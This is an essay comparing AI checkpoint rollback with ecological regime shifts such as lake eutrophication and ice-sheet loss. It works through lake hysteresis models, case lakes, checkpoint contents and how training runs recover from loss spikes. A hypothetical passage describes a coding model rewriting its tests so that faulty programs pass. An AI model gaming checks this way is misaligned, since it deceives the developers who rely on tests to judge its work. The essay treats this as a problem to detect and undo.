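# Does checkpoint rollback make AI training shifts reversible, unlike ecological ones?

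## The comparison with lakes and ice sheets, and the objection from saved weights

Checkpoint rollback means replacing an AI model's current weights with a copy saved earlier in training. Developers do this when a training run becomes unstable, for example, and they can also do it when a model has picked up unwanted behavior. No one can restore a saved copy of a lake after it turns from clear to murky, or of an ice sheet after it begins to collapse. People compare sudden changes in AI systems to sudden changes in ecosystems, and much of the worry about ecosystems comes from how hard those changes are to undo. If a developer can undo a bad change in a model by loading a file, the comparison seems to fail where it was supposed to be most useful.

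### Weights, checkpoints and dispositions

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots and coding assistants, consists mostly of numbers called weights, often many billions of them. Together with a fairly short program for combining them, the weights determine how the model responds to any input. The developer starts with random weights and then runs training, an automatic procedure that feeds data through the model, measures how far the output falls from a target (or how much reward it earns), and slightly adjusts the weights in the direction that would have improved the result. Training repeats these steps a very large number of times. It usually begins with predicting text and continues with stages that reward the kinds of answers and actions the developer prefers.

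Engineers save the weights at intervals during training. Each saved copy is a checkpoint, and it usually includes the other data needed to resume training from that point. Checkpoints were originally meant to protect against hardware failures during long runs, since a team with a recent checkpoint loses hours of work instead of weeks. They can also be used for a rollback, in which the team discards the current weights and continues from an earlier checkpoint.

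A team would usually want to roll back a disposition, meaning a lasting tendency of a model to behave in a certain way across many situations. Examples are a tendency to flatter users whatever the subject and a tendency to tamper with the tests meant to check the model's code. A single wrong date in one answer would not count. Developers cannot read a disposition from the weights as they would read a setting from a configuration file. They have to infer it from behaviour, or from research methods that examine the model's internal computation and are still far from complete. A training shift is a lasting change in a model's dispositions produced by training, and a clean checkpoint is one that the developer saved before the unwanted disposition arose.

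Lakes and models can both be described in terms of a state and a driver. The state is what the system is like at a given moment, such as the phosphorus in a lake's water or the weights of a model. The driver is the outside condition that pushes the state, such as the phosphorus flowing in from farmland and sewage or the rewards and data used in training. A rollback restores an earlier state but does not by itself change the driver.

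### Regime shifts

Ecologists use the term regime shift for a large, persistent change in how a system behaves, kept in place by the system's own feedbacks. In their review *Regime shifts and transformations in social-ecological systems*, Rocha, Schill and colleagues (2025) add that the change is abrupt, and they apply the term to ecosystems together with the people who live off them and alter them. A lake that takes in too much phosphorus can turn from clear to murky with algae, and stay murky after the inflow falls again. The Greenland ice sheet may have a temperature tipping point beyond which it would keep shrinking, and cooling to just below that point might not bring the ice back. The review's other examples include coral reefs overrun by algae and the collapse of cooperation among people.

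Feedbacks hold a regime in place. In the Amazon, trees release moisture that falls as rain and sustains the trees. On a damaged reef, algae occupy the space and trap sediment, so fewer young corals settle and the algae keep the space. Ending the original disturbance does not stop these feedbacks.

This result is called hysteresis. The state depends on the system's history, and the driver has to go back further than the level that caused the shift before the shift reverses. For example, Rocha and colleagues cite observational studies that put the change from forest to savanna at about 1,500 millimetres of rain a year, and the change from savanna back to forest at about 2,000. On those figures, a region with 1,700 millimetres could be either, depending on which it was before. If rainfall in a forest region fell below 1,500 millimetres and then recovered to 1,600, the region would still be savanna.

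This is why the review describes some regime shifts as "sometimes impossible to reverse on time scales relevant for management and policy". The time scales matter because a change can be irreversible in two senses. It is irreversible in a relative sense if reversing it would take too long or cost too much for anyone concerned, and in a categorical sense if nothing would reverse it at all. Relative irreversibility is enough to justify most of the practical alarm about lakes and forests, since a lake that would take several centuries to clear by itself would not clear in the lifetime of anyone now living beside it.

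### Why anyone compares the two

The most obvious reason to compare AI training with a lake is that both can show little visible response to steady pressure and then change substantially. Training proceeds in small steps, but a model's behaviour sometimes changes in large ones. In an effect called grokking, a small network memorises its training examples and fails on new ones for a long time, then learns to answer the new ones correctly within a fairly short stretch of further training. Researchers have also found that a little extra training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can leave a model giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to code.

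Shared vocabulary makes the comparison easier. Machine-learning researchers often call sudden changes during training phase transitions, a term from physics, and Rocha and colleagues treat phase transitions as the physicists' name for what ecologists call regime shifts. The mathematics behind both is bifurcation theory, the study of how a small change in conditions can alter a system's long-run behaviour. According to the review, researchers have also applied it to finance, cancer, voting, segregation and music. AI training is not on that list, but nothing in the mathematics excludes it.

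Regime shifts are hard to predict, and managers who expect a proportional response to each added bit of pressure may learn of the danger only after the shift. Developers who add one more round of training are in a somewhat similar position. The ecological cases also give them a practical reason not to assume that a small change will have a small effect, or that easing off will restore the earlier state.

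The comparison is looser than the vocabulary suggests, because suddenness and hysteresis are separate properties. A system can tip abruptly and tip straight back when the driver returns to its old level. Ecologists have long had a category for this reversible kind of tipping, though Rocha and colleagues complain that people apply such categories too rigidly. So a sharp jump on a training curve is not, by itself, evidence that the change would be hard to undo.

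Rocha and colleagues distinguish regime shifts from transformations, which are changes people make deliberately to reach a goal. Training doesn't fit neatly into either category. The developer intends to change the model, but an unwanted disposition arises from the same process that produces the wanted skills. People who pollute a lake, by contrast, aren't trying to improve it. A developer who rolls back to remove the disposition could therefore lose wanted skills too.

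### "No save points"

A remark in an online discussion illustrates the difference that rollback seems to make. In May 2026 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher known for arguing that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, published *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* on the forum LessWrong. He argued that humanity will get only one real try at building machine superintelligence safely. In the comments, a sceptical reader asked whether any extinction threat would allow more than one real try, and offered global warming, continued for a very long time, as one of three test cases.

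A commenter replied that warming would hardly kill all of humanity, although a runaway release of methane would be impossible to recover from, and that geoengineering might be able to reverse ordinary warming. But the commenter wrote that warming is generally hard to reverse, and so it resembles an "ongoing life problem with things happening and no save points". The commenter contrasted this with engineers who can repeatedly try slightly different things without losing anything.

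The image comes from video games, where the game records the player's progress at a save point so that the player can reload after a fatal mistake and continue from there. Yudkowsky had used the same image in the post itself, joking that France, having fallen in 1940, reloads from 1929 and builds better fortifications. Another reader suggested borrowing the gaming term "Ironman Mode", a setting that removes the option to reload.

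Other commenters disagreed about warming, and two of them counted it as a problem with many tries, because if one measure disappoints, people can turn to another, such as clean energy, carbon capture or taxes on fossil fuels. But this does not really contradict the remark about save points. Each new measure starts from the planet with whatever warming has already happened, whereas reloading would restore the planet as it was before the first try.

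The same commenter seems to have regarded AI as the worse problem, adding that people worry about warming when they have "nothing even worse to worry about". That makes the phrase slightly awkward for comparing AI with ecology, because an AI model is the one thing in that discussion with almost literal save points, which engineers make routinely.

### The argument from rollback

Put in its strongest order, the objection to the ecological comparison has four premises:

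1. Ecological shifts are hard to reverse because nobody can put the earlier state back.
2. Loading a checkpoint puts the earlier state of a model back exactly.
3. What is bad about a training shift lies in the weights.
4. The developer will detect the shift and choose to roll back.

Therefore training shifts are reversible where ecological ones are not.

An imaginary case shows the appeal. A company trains a coding model by rewarding it whenever its programs pass a set of tests, and saves a checkpoint every week. In the sixth week, evaluators notice that the model rewrites the tests so that faulty programs pass. They check the saved copies and find no trace of this behavior in the one from the third week. The company loads that copy and deletes the later ones. Losing three weeks of training is expensive, but the company again has a model that doesn't rewrite the tests.

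Suppose a lake authority discovers in the sixth year that its lake has turned murky. It has good records of the third year, perhaps including the phosphorus concentration and the number of pike, but it cannot use them to restore the lake directly, as the company can restore its model by copying a file. The remedies that Rocha and colleagues list for lakes are changing the nutrient supply, dredging, and altering the food web. Each starts with the murky lake and tries to improve it, and some lakes do recover this way.

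Premise 1 is that ecological shifts are hard to reverse because the earlier state is out of reach. The objection depends on this explanation, since a checkpoint supplies the earlier state. Someone who thought that ecological shifts persist mainly for another reason would want to know whether a checkpoint addresses that reason too.

The important word in Premise 2 is "exactly". A restored wetland resembles the old one to some degree, but an uncorrupted checkpoint file holds the same numbers as on the day the engineers saved it. The premise assumes that the developer kept a checkpoint from early enough in training to be clean.

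Premise 3 concerns where the harm is. It implies that once the old weights are restored, nothing that mattered about the training shift remains. This doesn't follow from the definition of a training shift, though it can seem to, because a shift is a change in a model's dispositions and the model carries its dispositions in its weights.

Premise 4 is the claim that the developer will roll back, not just that it could. This requires the developer to notice the new disposition and then decide to restore the old checkpoint. Whether it notices depends on the detection lag, the time between when a disposition appears and when it is discovered. Its decision depends partly on the competitive value of the old checkpoint, which is what that model is worth to the developer given what rivals' models can do by then. In the imaginary case, the lag was at most three weeks and the old model was still worth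 having.

A defender of the objection could drop premise 4 and keep a more modest conclusion, that a developer with a clean checkpoint can always reverse a training shift, whether or not it does so. That would still be a real difference from the lake, but a much less reassuring one, since people who worry about abrupt changes in AI want to know whether a bad disposition will actually go away. The full conclusion needs all four premises. They call for different kinds of evidence, so we have to test them in turn, starting with what keeps a murky lake murky.

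## What hysteresis and irreversibility mean in a lake or an ice sheet

Many lakes stay murky because their sediment holds phosphorus that flowed in over earlier decades. Under some conditions, this phosphorus returns to the water and feeds algae, even after people have cut the supply from outside. How hard such a lake is to restore depends largely on how fast the sediment can release phosphorus compared with how fast the lake loses it.

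*Management of eutrophication for lakes subject to potentially irreversible change* (Carpenter, Ludwig and Brock, 1999) sorts over-fertilised lakes into three classes by how they respond when people reduce the phosphorus inflow and do nothing else. A reversible lake recovers immediately and in proportion to the cut. A hysteretic lake recovers only if the cut is extreme and lasts for some time. An irreversible lake does not recover, however large the cut.

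The last label, "irreversible", means only that cutting inflow alone cannot restore the lake. *Ecological and Social Dynamics in Simple Models of Ecosystem Management* (Carpenter, Brock and Hanson, 1999) uses the same classes and adds that irreversible lakes need further interventions to recover.

### A lake in one equation

A single equation can produce all three classes. It follows the amount of phosphorus in the water, x, over time:

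dx/dt = a − bx + x^q/(1 + x^q)

The left side is the rate at which x changes. The term a is the inflow of phosphorus from outside, and b is the loss rate, so bx is the phosphorus that leaves through the outlet or settles to the bottom. The last term is phosphorus recycled from the sediment. It is close to zero when x is small, rises around x = 1 and levels off at 1. A larger q makes the rise steeper.

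These quantities have no units because the equation is scaled. The fuller version in *Network resilience* (2020) has two more constants, the maximum rate of recycling and the concentration at which recycling runs at half that rate. Dividing through by them removes both. An x of 1 is then the half-rate concentration, and an a of 0.05 is an inflow equal to 5% of the maximum recycling rate. The scaled b is the lake's losses relative to what the sediment can return.

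*Regime Shifts in Lakes*, a draft chapter from a book by Stephen Carpenter, explains why phosphorus recycling in deep lakes should start slowly and then climb. In summer, a warm upper layer floats on the cold water and cuts it off from the air. Dead algae sink into the cold layer and use up oxygen as they rot. While some oxygen remains, iron in the mud holds on to the phosphorus. Once the oxygen is gone, the iron dissolves and releases the phosphorus, so more algae grow, sink and rot. Recycling therefore goes from very little in a clear lake to a great deal in a murky one.

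To see where the lake can settle, set dx/dt to zero. With q = 2 this gives

a = bx − x²/(1 + x²)

The right side is the inflow that would hold the lake at concentration x. If it always increases with x, each inflow has exactly one equilibrium concentration, and reducing the inflow takes the lake back through the same concentrations it passed on the way up. If it increases, then decreases, then increases again, some inflows have three equilibrium concentrations. The lowest and highest are stable. The middle one is unstable, so the lake drifts down to the clear state from below it and up to the turbid state from above it.

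The value of b determines which of these happens. The slope of the right side is b − 2x/(1 + x²)², and the subtracted term is largest at x = 1/√3, where it equals 3√3/8, or about 0.65. If b is above 0.65, the slope is positive everywhere and the lake is reversible. Such a lake can still respond sharply to a small change in inflow. At b = 0.70, raising the inflow by a fifth, from 0.142 to 0.170, doubles the phosphorus in the water from 0.4 to 0.8, and lowering the inflow to 0.142 again brings the phosphorus back to 0.4.

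At b = 0.52 the lake is hysteretic. Suppose it starts clear and the inflow a rises slowly. The phosphorus concentration x reaches about 0.31 when a is about 0.074. Above that inflow there is no clear state, and x climbs to about 1.44. If the lake authority then cuts the inflow to 0.05, x falls only to 1.31, although it was 0.13 at the same inflow before the lake tipped. The lake clears only when the inflow falls below about 0.020, roughly a quarter of the level that tipped it.

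The shift is irreversible if the lake can stay turbid with no inflow. Setting the inflow a to zero and dividing by x gives bx² − x + b = 0, which has real solutions only when b is 0.5 or less. At b = 0.45, the lake tips when the inflow passes about 0.054, and x jumps to about 1.83. Stopping the inflow lowers x to about 1.60, where it stays because recycling replaces everything the lake loses.

| Loss rate b | Class | Turns turbid when a rises above | Clears when a falls below |
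| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.70 | Reversible | No threshold | No threshold |
| 0.52 | Hysteretic | 0.074 | 0.020 |
| 0.45 | Irreversible by cutting inflow alone | 0.054 | Never |

The difference between 0.52 and 0.45 is small enough that a lake manager would have trouble measuring it, but it determines whether a deep enough cut can restore the lake or no cut can. If the lake is irreversible, the manager can still change b, for example by flushing the lake faster. According to the lake chapter in Winder and Liljenström (2016), *COMPLEX Final Scientific Report, Volume 2*, which uses a step-by-step version of the same equation, changing b is the only way to restore such a lake.

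The boundaries at 0.5 and 0.65 apply only to q = 2. Winder and Liljenström report that with q = 4, a lake is irreversible at loss rates below about 0.57. *Balls, cups, and quasi-potentials* (2015) uses q = 8 and a loss rate of 1. A lake with that loss rate would be safely reversible at q = 2, but the steeper recycling at q = 8 gives it two stable states at the same inflow of 0.53, one near x = 0.54 and the other near 1.49. So the class of a lake depends on the shape of its recycling curve as well as on its losses, and nobody can determine that shape by looking at the water. Carpenter and colleagues present their own lake models, which build on this one, as something like metaphors, meant to illustrate general patterns rather than make specific predictions, and the numbers here seem best read the same way.

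### Three lakes after the cut

Lake Washington, beside Seattle, comes close to the reversible class. Sewage had degraded its water by the 1950s. *Regime Shifts in Lakes* reports that diversion of the sewage began in 1963 and was 99% complete by 1967, and that the water improved noticeably within a year. By 1975, visibility had increased from 1 metre to 4, and total phosphorus had fallen from 70 to 16 milligrams per cubic metre. Such quick recoveries are most common in lakes with deep, cold, oxygen-rich water. Lakes that flush rapidly, or that were polluted for only a few years, also tend to recover well.

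Shagawa Lake in Minnesota had taken in sewage from the town of Ely since the late 1800s. In 1973 a new treatment plant cut the phosphorus entering the lake by 80%. Meyers's *Lake eutrophication, Shagawa Lake, Minnesota, USA* records that oxygen-free conditions persisted in 1981 because the sediment kept releasing phosphorus. According to the draft chapter, models had predicted that the yearly average concentration would fall from 51 to 12 milligrams per cubic metre, but it fell only to 29. Summer concentrations, which matter most for algae, did not change. In 1991 the lake had still not recovered, although enough water had passed through it to replace its contents 24 times.

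Shagawa's eighteen years without recovery could mean that the lake has a second stable state, which would make it hysteretic or irreversible, or that its sediment holds a large store of phosphorus that empties slowly. The record doesn't settle which. The equation leaves out the second possibility because it treats recycling as a fixed response to the phosphorus in the water, as if the sediment could never run out of phosphorus. But some other lakes with delayed responses did clear once their sediment had lost enough of it.

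The third lake did recover. Ibelings, Portielje and colleagues (2007), in *Resilience of Alternative Stable States during the Recovery of Shallow Lakes*, analysed more than 30 years of data from Lake Veluwe in the Netherlands, which covers about 3,000 hectares and averages only 1.5 metres deep. Treated sewage and streams from farmland had made it turbid by the early 1970s. In 1979 the authorities cut the phosphorus load from more than 3 grams per square metre a year to about 1 and began flushing the lake with cleaner water in winter.

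Phosphorus and algae soon fell to about a quarter of their peak levels, but the water stayed murky. In 1969 stoneworts, the plants that had carpeted the lake bed, still covered a good part of it even with more than 0.20 milligrams of phosphorus per litre. They then disappeared, and came back around 1990 only after the concentration had dropped below 0.10. The whole lake was clear again in 1996, 17 years after the cut.

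Ibelings and colleagues attribute the delay mostly to loose mud rather than sediment phosphorus. Bream stirred up the mud as they fed on the bottom, and wind kept it suspended because there were no plants to hold it down. Between 1993 and 1998, commercial fishermen removed about 30 kilograms of bream per hectare each year. As the bream declined, the stoneworts spread into deeper water and zebra mussels, which filter the water, returned. Dredging and record rain clouded the lake in 2002, but it cleared again the following year.

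This is good evidence of hysteresis in one lake, but it has weaknesses. The estimates of plant cover before 1969 come from counts of the birds that ate the plants. Severe winters in the 1980s may have helped end the algae's dominance. The researchers can't be sure what would have happened had the bream stayed, and they accept that field data alone cannot prove that alternative stable states exist. Still, to recover, the lake needed phosphorus to fall to about half the concentration at which the plants had once survived, and it probably needed a good deal of fishing as well. The researchers add that phosphorus and algae have fallen sharply in many other Dutch lakes without the water becoming clearer.

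### Do real lakes have two stable states?

The case for two states rests largely on observable mechanisms, which *Alternative Attractors of Shallow Lakes* (Scheffer, 2001) describes for ponds and shallow lakes. In turbid water, too little light reaches the bottom for plants to grow. Without plants, waves and fish stir up the sediment, and the tiny animals that eat algae have nowhere to hide from fish. In clear water, plants hold the sediment in place and take up nutrients. Each condition therefore tends to maintain itself. In a detailed simulation called PCLake, described in *Mowing Submerged Macrophytes in Shallow Lakes with Alternative Stable States*, as in the simple equation, a lake turns turbid at a much higher nutrient load than the load at which it recovers. The effect is most likely in lakes less than about 4 metres deep.

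But feedbacks can exist and still be too weak to keep a lake in one state for decades. Davidson and Sayer argue that alternative stable states aren't needed to explain how algae respond to nutrients over the longer term. Their evidence includes data from 902 lakes in Denmark and North America. In a single summer, lakes with similar nutrient levels differ widely in chlorophyll, the green pigment used to measure algae, and the scattered data points can easily look like two groups.

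The test was to average over more years. If lakes sat in one of two states, averaging out the year-to-year noise should make the two groups more distinct, and a single trend line should fit no better than before. If the scatter came from that noise, the groups should merge and the line should fit better. The test could distinguish simulated data sets with alternative states from those without. In the real lakes, the two groups did not appear. With five-year averages, nutrients accounted for more than 80% of the variation in chlorophyll.

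Davidson and Sayer also cite sediment records from three shallow lakes. The records show decades of gradual biological change before the lakes lost their underwater plants, with no clear sign of a sudden jump. An earlier review of 135 reported regime shifts in fresh waters found that very few met strict criteria.

This is strong evidence against the idea that most shallow lakes switch between two sharply different levels of algae at the same nutrient concentration. It bears less directly on the lake equation, because the analysis compares algae with the phosphorus in the water, whereas the equation's hysteresis is between the phosphorus in the water and the inflow. If sediment keeps a lake's phosphorus high after people cut the inflow, its algae will be high too, and the lake will still fit the trend line. Shagawa could do this for 18 years without standing out. The chlorophyll values also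 showed no sign of two groups, which counts somewhat against the recycling explanation, but the lakes differed in inflow and size, which would blur any groups.

Hysteresis in Lake Veluwe would also be hard to spot by this method, because the lake's algae fell along with its phosphorus, as the trend line would predict. Its water clarity and plants lagged behind.

Critics of alternative stable states agree that lakes respond late, because fish live for years, buried seeds persist and sediment changes slowly. Long-term studies have found that fish and plants lag changes in nutrients by 10 to 15 years. A 15-year lag and a second stable state look much the same at first, but they differ in what should be done next. Keeping nutrient inflow low is enough if the lake is only responding late, but may not be if it is in a second stable state. In that case, removing fish could have a lasting effect,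 which the critics think is unlikely without lower nutrients.

Slow recovery is common in lakes, but proven hysteresis is much rarer, so treating the textbook shallow lake as typical would be too generous to the theory.

### Why an ice sheet does not regrow the way it melted

Ice sheets have a feedback that depends on height. Air gets colder with altitude, typically by about 6.5°C per kilometre, so the top of a thick ice sheet is far colder than bare ground in the same place would be. When the ice thins, its surface sinks into warmer air and melts faster.

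Suppose, using invented numbers, that the top of an ice sheet is at 2,500 metres, on land 500 metres above sea level, and that snow survives the summer only above 1,500 metres. Enough of the surface is above that line for snowfall to replace the ice that melts. If the climate warms by 2°C, the line rises by about 300 metres, to 1,800. Suppose this is just enough that snowfall no longer replaces the melt. The ice thins, more of its surface sinks below the line, and it keeps shrinking without any further warming.

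If the climate then cools by 2°C, the line returns to 1,500 metres. A full ice sheet would survive with the line at that height, but on bare ground at 500 metres each summer melts the winter's snow. Ice can't start building up there again until the line drops to 500 metres, which takes another 6.5°C of cooling. The extra cooling needed is usually smaller in reality, partly because ice can start again on mountains and spread downhill. Regrowth still requires a colder climate than survival does, because ice helps to maintain the cold surface it depends on.

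Much of the ice in West Antarctica has a second feedback because it rests on ground below sea level that gets deeper inland. As the edge retreats into deeper water, the ice there is thicker and flows out faster, causing further retreat. Simulations of Antarctica therefore show a loop like that of the hysteretic lake, in which not all the ice lost in a warmer climate grows back when the temperature returns to today's level.

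Large ice sheets respond to warming over centuries to thousands of years, which makes ice loss very long-lasting but also leaves time to act. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (Hastings, Petrovskii and colleagues, 2026) points out, with particular reference to coral reefs, that ecological change near a tipping point can unfold slowly, so relatively quick action may rescue a system that has in effect already tipped.

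In the lake equation with b = 0.52, if the inflow rises to 0.08, above the tipping level, the lake no longer has a clear state and x starts to climb. If the authority cuts the inflow back to 0.05 before x passes about 0.58, the lake returns to clear water, but the same cut made later leaves it turbid. Exceeding the tipping level therefore does lasting damage only if the inflow stays high long enough for x to pass that point.

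Simulations suggest that much of Greenland's ice could survive warming beyond the level that would eventually melt most of it, if the temperature came down far enough within a few centuries. Some ice would still melt in the meantime and raise sea levels. Whether a shift can be reversed therefore depends on how long the pressure lasts as well as how strong it is.

### Irreversible for whom, and by what means

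Researchers often leave the word "irreversible" undefined. For *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2025) read 996 scientific articles in full and picked out the 91 in which reversibility or irreversibility mattered to the argument. Of those 91, 74.7% gave no explicit definition, and the rest did not agree on one.

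The same lake can fall into different categories depending on the definition. Buhr and colleagues quote a definition from the climate scientist Timothy Lenton, under which a change is irreversible if the system does not recover when the driver returns to just below the tipping point and needs a larger change to do so. The lake with b = 0.52 is irreversible by that definition but only hysteretic by the one Carpenter, Ludwig and Brock use. A team studying ice uses "irreversible" for something close to hysteresis and "permanently irreversible" for the stronger case.

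Whether a change counts as irreversible also depends on the timescale used. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, changed its definition from one report to a later one. The earlier definition compares a system's recovery time with the time the disturbance took, while the later one compares it with whatever timescale is of interest. Suppose a lake turns turbid over 10 years and would clear naturally in 60. The change is irreversible under the earlier definition. Under the later one, it is irreversible for somebody planning 20 years ahead but reversible for somebody planning 200 years ahead.

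Buhr and colleagues attribute much of this variety to the distinction between relative and categorical irreversibility, and they give extinction as an example of the categorical kind. The relative kind can cover very different timescales. Two influential climate studies in their sample contrast a "political" time horizon of less than a century with an "ethical" one of 1,000 or 10,000 years. According to the review, ecologists tend to be vaguer about time than climate scientists.

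The review lists heavy water pollution as an example of the categorical sense. That seems wrong as a general rule, since Lake Washington and Lake Veluwe both recovered. Even the irreversible lake in the equation would clear if someone changed its loss rate. Lake pollution is more often irreversible in the relative sense, in large part because of cost. Buhr and colleagues note that calling something irreversible can amount to deciding that its effects are "too costly to reverse".

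Both of the climate panel's definitions also refer to recovery by natural processes, so a lake that people clear by dredging has not recovered in that sense. A rollback is an intervention too, so a fair comparison with AI has to include what people can do for a lake, and at what cost, as well as what happens when they leave it alone.

### What premise 1 gets right

Many ecological shifts are hard to reverse. Premise 1 of the argument from rollback attributes this to nobody being able to put the earlier state back, but people do have ways of reversing the damage to lakes. The National Academies Press volume on restoring aquatic ecosystems describes more than 25 methods for restoring or improving lakes, which vary widely in cost and effectiveness. Some remove phosphorus and others lock it into the sediment. Cost limits treatments that add chemicals to the water to small and medium-sized lakes.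 Many communities could not afford to restore a large lake, and not every attempt succeeds.

The reason behind the premise is less secure. Lake Washington cleared after people diverted the sewage, without anyone restoring an earlier copy of the lake. In Shagawa the obstacle to recovery was phosphorus stored in the mud, and in Lake Veluwe it was a combination of fish, wind and missing plants. In other places the obstacle is the inflow. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Study shows eutrophic lakes may not recover for a millennium* reports Carpenter's finding that, without substantial changes in how people manage soil, recovery from this kind of pollution could take a thousand years. Farmland holds so much phosphorus that erosion would keep carrying it into the water even if someone could reset the lake directly.

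Premise 1 is fair in the relative sense of irreversibility, because many ecological shifts are slow and expensive to reverse. Categorical losses also occur, but often within a shift that is otherwise reversible. A lake might clear in 20 years and an ice sheet might regrow over many thousands, but a species that died out in the meantime would still be gone.

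## What a rollback restores, and when it has worked

Premise 2 of the argument from rollback is that loading a checkpoint restores a model's earlier state exactly. This is true of the weights if the file is undamaged. How much else comes back depends on what the engineers saved with the weights and what they want the old copy for.

### What a checkpoint holds

| Part of a full checkpoint | Purpose |
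| --- | --- |
| Weights | Running the model at all |
| Optimiser state | Setting the size and direction of the next training step |
| Place in the learning-rate schedule | Keeping the steps as large or small as the training plan requires at that stage |
| Place in the training data | Carrying on with new data, or replaying or skipping particular parts of the old |

The optimiser is the procedure that adjusts the weights, and many developers use a version of one called Adam. Molybog, Albert and colleagues (2023), in *A Theory on Adam Instability in Large-Scale Machine Learning*, set out its rule, which uses two running averages for every weight. One of them, m, averages the recent gradients, which indicate which way the weight should move and how strongly. The other, v, averages their squares. Each step changes the weight by

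−η · m / (√v + ε)

where η is the learning rate and ε is a very small number that prevents division by zero. If the recent gradients all point the same way, the weight moves by roughly η. If they cancel out, it hardly moves. The optimiser state consists of m and v.

Both averages fade quickly. With common settings, the influence of an old gradient on v halves about every 14 steps, so a run that loses its optimiser state can soon rebuild one. Partway through training the largest of its six open models, which has about 375 billion weights, the K2 Team (2026, *K2-Horizon*) changed the data mixture, deliberately discarded the optimiser state and continued from the weights alone. The team raised the learning rate gradually over the next 1,000 steps to help the model stabilise.

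A full checkpoint is several times the size of the weights. The finished 375-billion-weight model takes up 758 gigabytes. *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling*, an analysis by the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates checkpoint size at three four-byte numbers per weight. At that rate, a full checkpoint of the same model would take up about 4.5 terabytes.

### Serving, resuming and comparing

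A developer can use an old checkpoint to serve the old model again, resume training from it, or compare it with the new model.

Serving an old checkpoint means putting its weights back on the machines that answer users. This requires no optimiser state and no record of the data. But a deployed model's behaviour also depends on things outside the weights, such as the system prompt (instructions that the developer adds to every conversation). To get the old behaviour back exactly, the developer has to restore those too.

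To continue exactly as it would have without the interruption, training must resume from the full checkpoint. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe a strict test of this in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*. When ByteDance's engineers restart a run with improved code, they sometimes deliberately go back several steps and check that the new loss curve matches the old one bit for bit. (The loss measures how far the model's output is from its target.) When the curves match, the engineers have recovered the path of training as well as its starting point.

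Resuming from a checkpoint does not always reproduce the same training run. The K2 Team resumed their largest run ten times from around step 199,500. Six attempts reached step 199,538, and in five of them the loss jumped around there, starting at slightly different steps. Thousands of chips adding numbers in a slightly different order each time could explain these differences. The variation doesn't count against premise 2, which concerns the restored state rather than the training that follows. Someone rolling back a bad disposition would in any case want the later training to turn out differently.

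Comparing checkpoints can show when a disposition arose, though it doesn't change the model. The K2 Team usually kept one checkpoint every 5,000 steps for the long term, or about 90 over the 450,000 steps of the largest model's main training. A developer with such a set could test the middle checkpoint, then the middle of whichever half must contain the change, and so on. About seven tests would locate the onset to within 5,000 steps.

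This search works only if the disposition stays once it appears. In the team's 3.7-billion-weight model, scores on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning fell by about 28 percentage points at one checkpoint and recovered by the next one they evaluated.

Even so, lake authorities have nothing as good as a saved checkpoint. A developer can run a test invented this year on a checkpoint saved last year, but researchers had to estimate the early plant cover of Lake Veluwe from bird counts.

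### The cost of saving

How often it pays to save depends largely on how often the hardware fails. Epoch AI estimates that one H100, a widely used AI chip, fails about once in 50,000 hours. Meta trained its model Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 of them, so it could expect a failure roughly every three hours. Frequent saving limits the work lost, but each save also takes time. Epoch AI puts the share of training time lost at

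L(t) = c/t + gλt/2

where t is the time between saves, c is the time that each save costs, g is the number of chips and λ is the failure rate of one chip. The first term is the share of time spent saving. The second is the share lost to failures, since there are gλ failures an hour and each destroys, on average, half an interval of work. The total is lowest when the two terms are equal, which happens at t = √(2c/gλ).

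For Llama 3.1 405B, Epoch AI assumes that saving a checkpoint takes about 2.5 seconds, which makes the best interval between saves about 4 minutes. Saving and repeating lost work then each take about 1% of the training time, or 2.1% together. With a save every half hour, the same calculation shows that about 8% of the training time would be lost, nearly all of it to repeated work. These figures come from a model of the run, not from Meta's logs.

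Checkpoint intervals vary widely. Wan and colleagues mention systems that save every 30 minutes or every 100 steps, while their own system saves at every step and adds less than 0.9% to training time. The K2 Team saved about every 250 steps.

Frequent saving doesn't guarantee that a clean checkpoint will still exist months later. To recover from a hardware failure, engineers need only the latest copy, and Epoch AI describes schemes that hold it in the memory of other chips in the cluster. The K2 Team deleted older checkpoints during the run, except those kept for evaluation. Storage cost is a weak reason to keep fewer than the K2 Team did. Ninety full checkpoints of 4.5 terabytes each take up about 400 terabytes, which is not much for an organisation that can afford to train such a model.

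### Rewinding an unstable run

Engineers most often use rollback to rescue a run after a sudden jump in the loss (a loss spike). A well-known early case is PaLM, a 540-billion-weight model from Google in 2022. The PaLM team saw roughly 20 spikes, according to *COPUS* (2026). Molybog and colleagues report that the team restarted from a checkpoint about 100 steps before each spike and skipped some 200 to 500 batches of data, and the spike did not recur. When the team later fed the skipped batches to the model, the loss did not spike either. The spikes had come from the combination of particular data and a particular state of the model, so changing that combination was enough to prevent them.

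Many loss spikes need no rollback because the loss recovers within a few steps. However, *Every FLOP Counts* (2025) found that a wide spike could push a model's benchmark results close to chance. Its remedy is to skip the offending update and train on the same data later, without returning to an earlier checkpoint.

Continued training does not repair all damage. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) describes "irreversible steps" in the loss of a chemistry model, which did not recover as training continued. In *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models* (2025), researchers provoked a loss spike in a small model, which never returned to its original trajectory. They propose averaging several checkpoints from before a spike and resuming from the average. "Irreversible" here means only that continued training does not undo the damage, much as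 cutting nutrient inflow alone does not clear some lakes, but engineers can still restore a saved checkpoint.

The K2 Team describe how they now handle loss spikes in large training runs. Every 30 minutes, a program checks the loss at recent steps. The loss was normally around 0.9 on their largest model. If it has stayed above 0.97 for ten steps in a row and gone above 1.2 at least once, the program restarts the run from the last checkpoint before the spike began. If the spike recurs, engineers choose an older checkpoint by hand.

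In 40 cases the team had to go back further than the latest checkpoint. The deepest of these discarded 4,217 steps, just under 1% of the model's main training. On another occasion the loss started rising at step 84,114 and went from about 0.9 to 5.4. The team resumed from step 82,001, and the second pass over the same steps was uneventful.

In the first of the run's two phases, 69% of the spikes happened during stretches of training that the team later discarded. The finished model contains nothing from those stretches, because its weights descend only from the checkpoints the team returned to. This strongly supports premise 2. By contrast, when a lake authority abandons a failed treatment, the chemicals it used are still in the lake.

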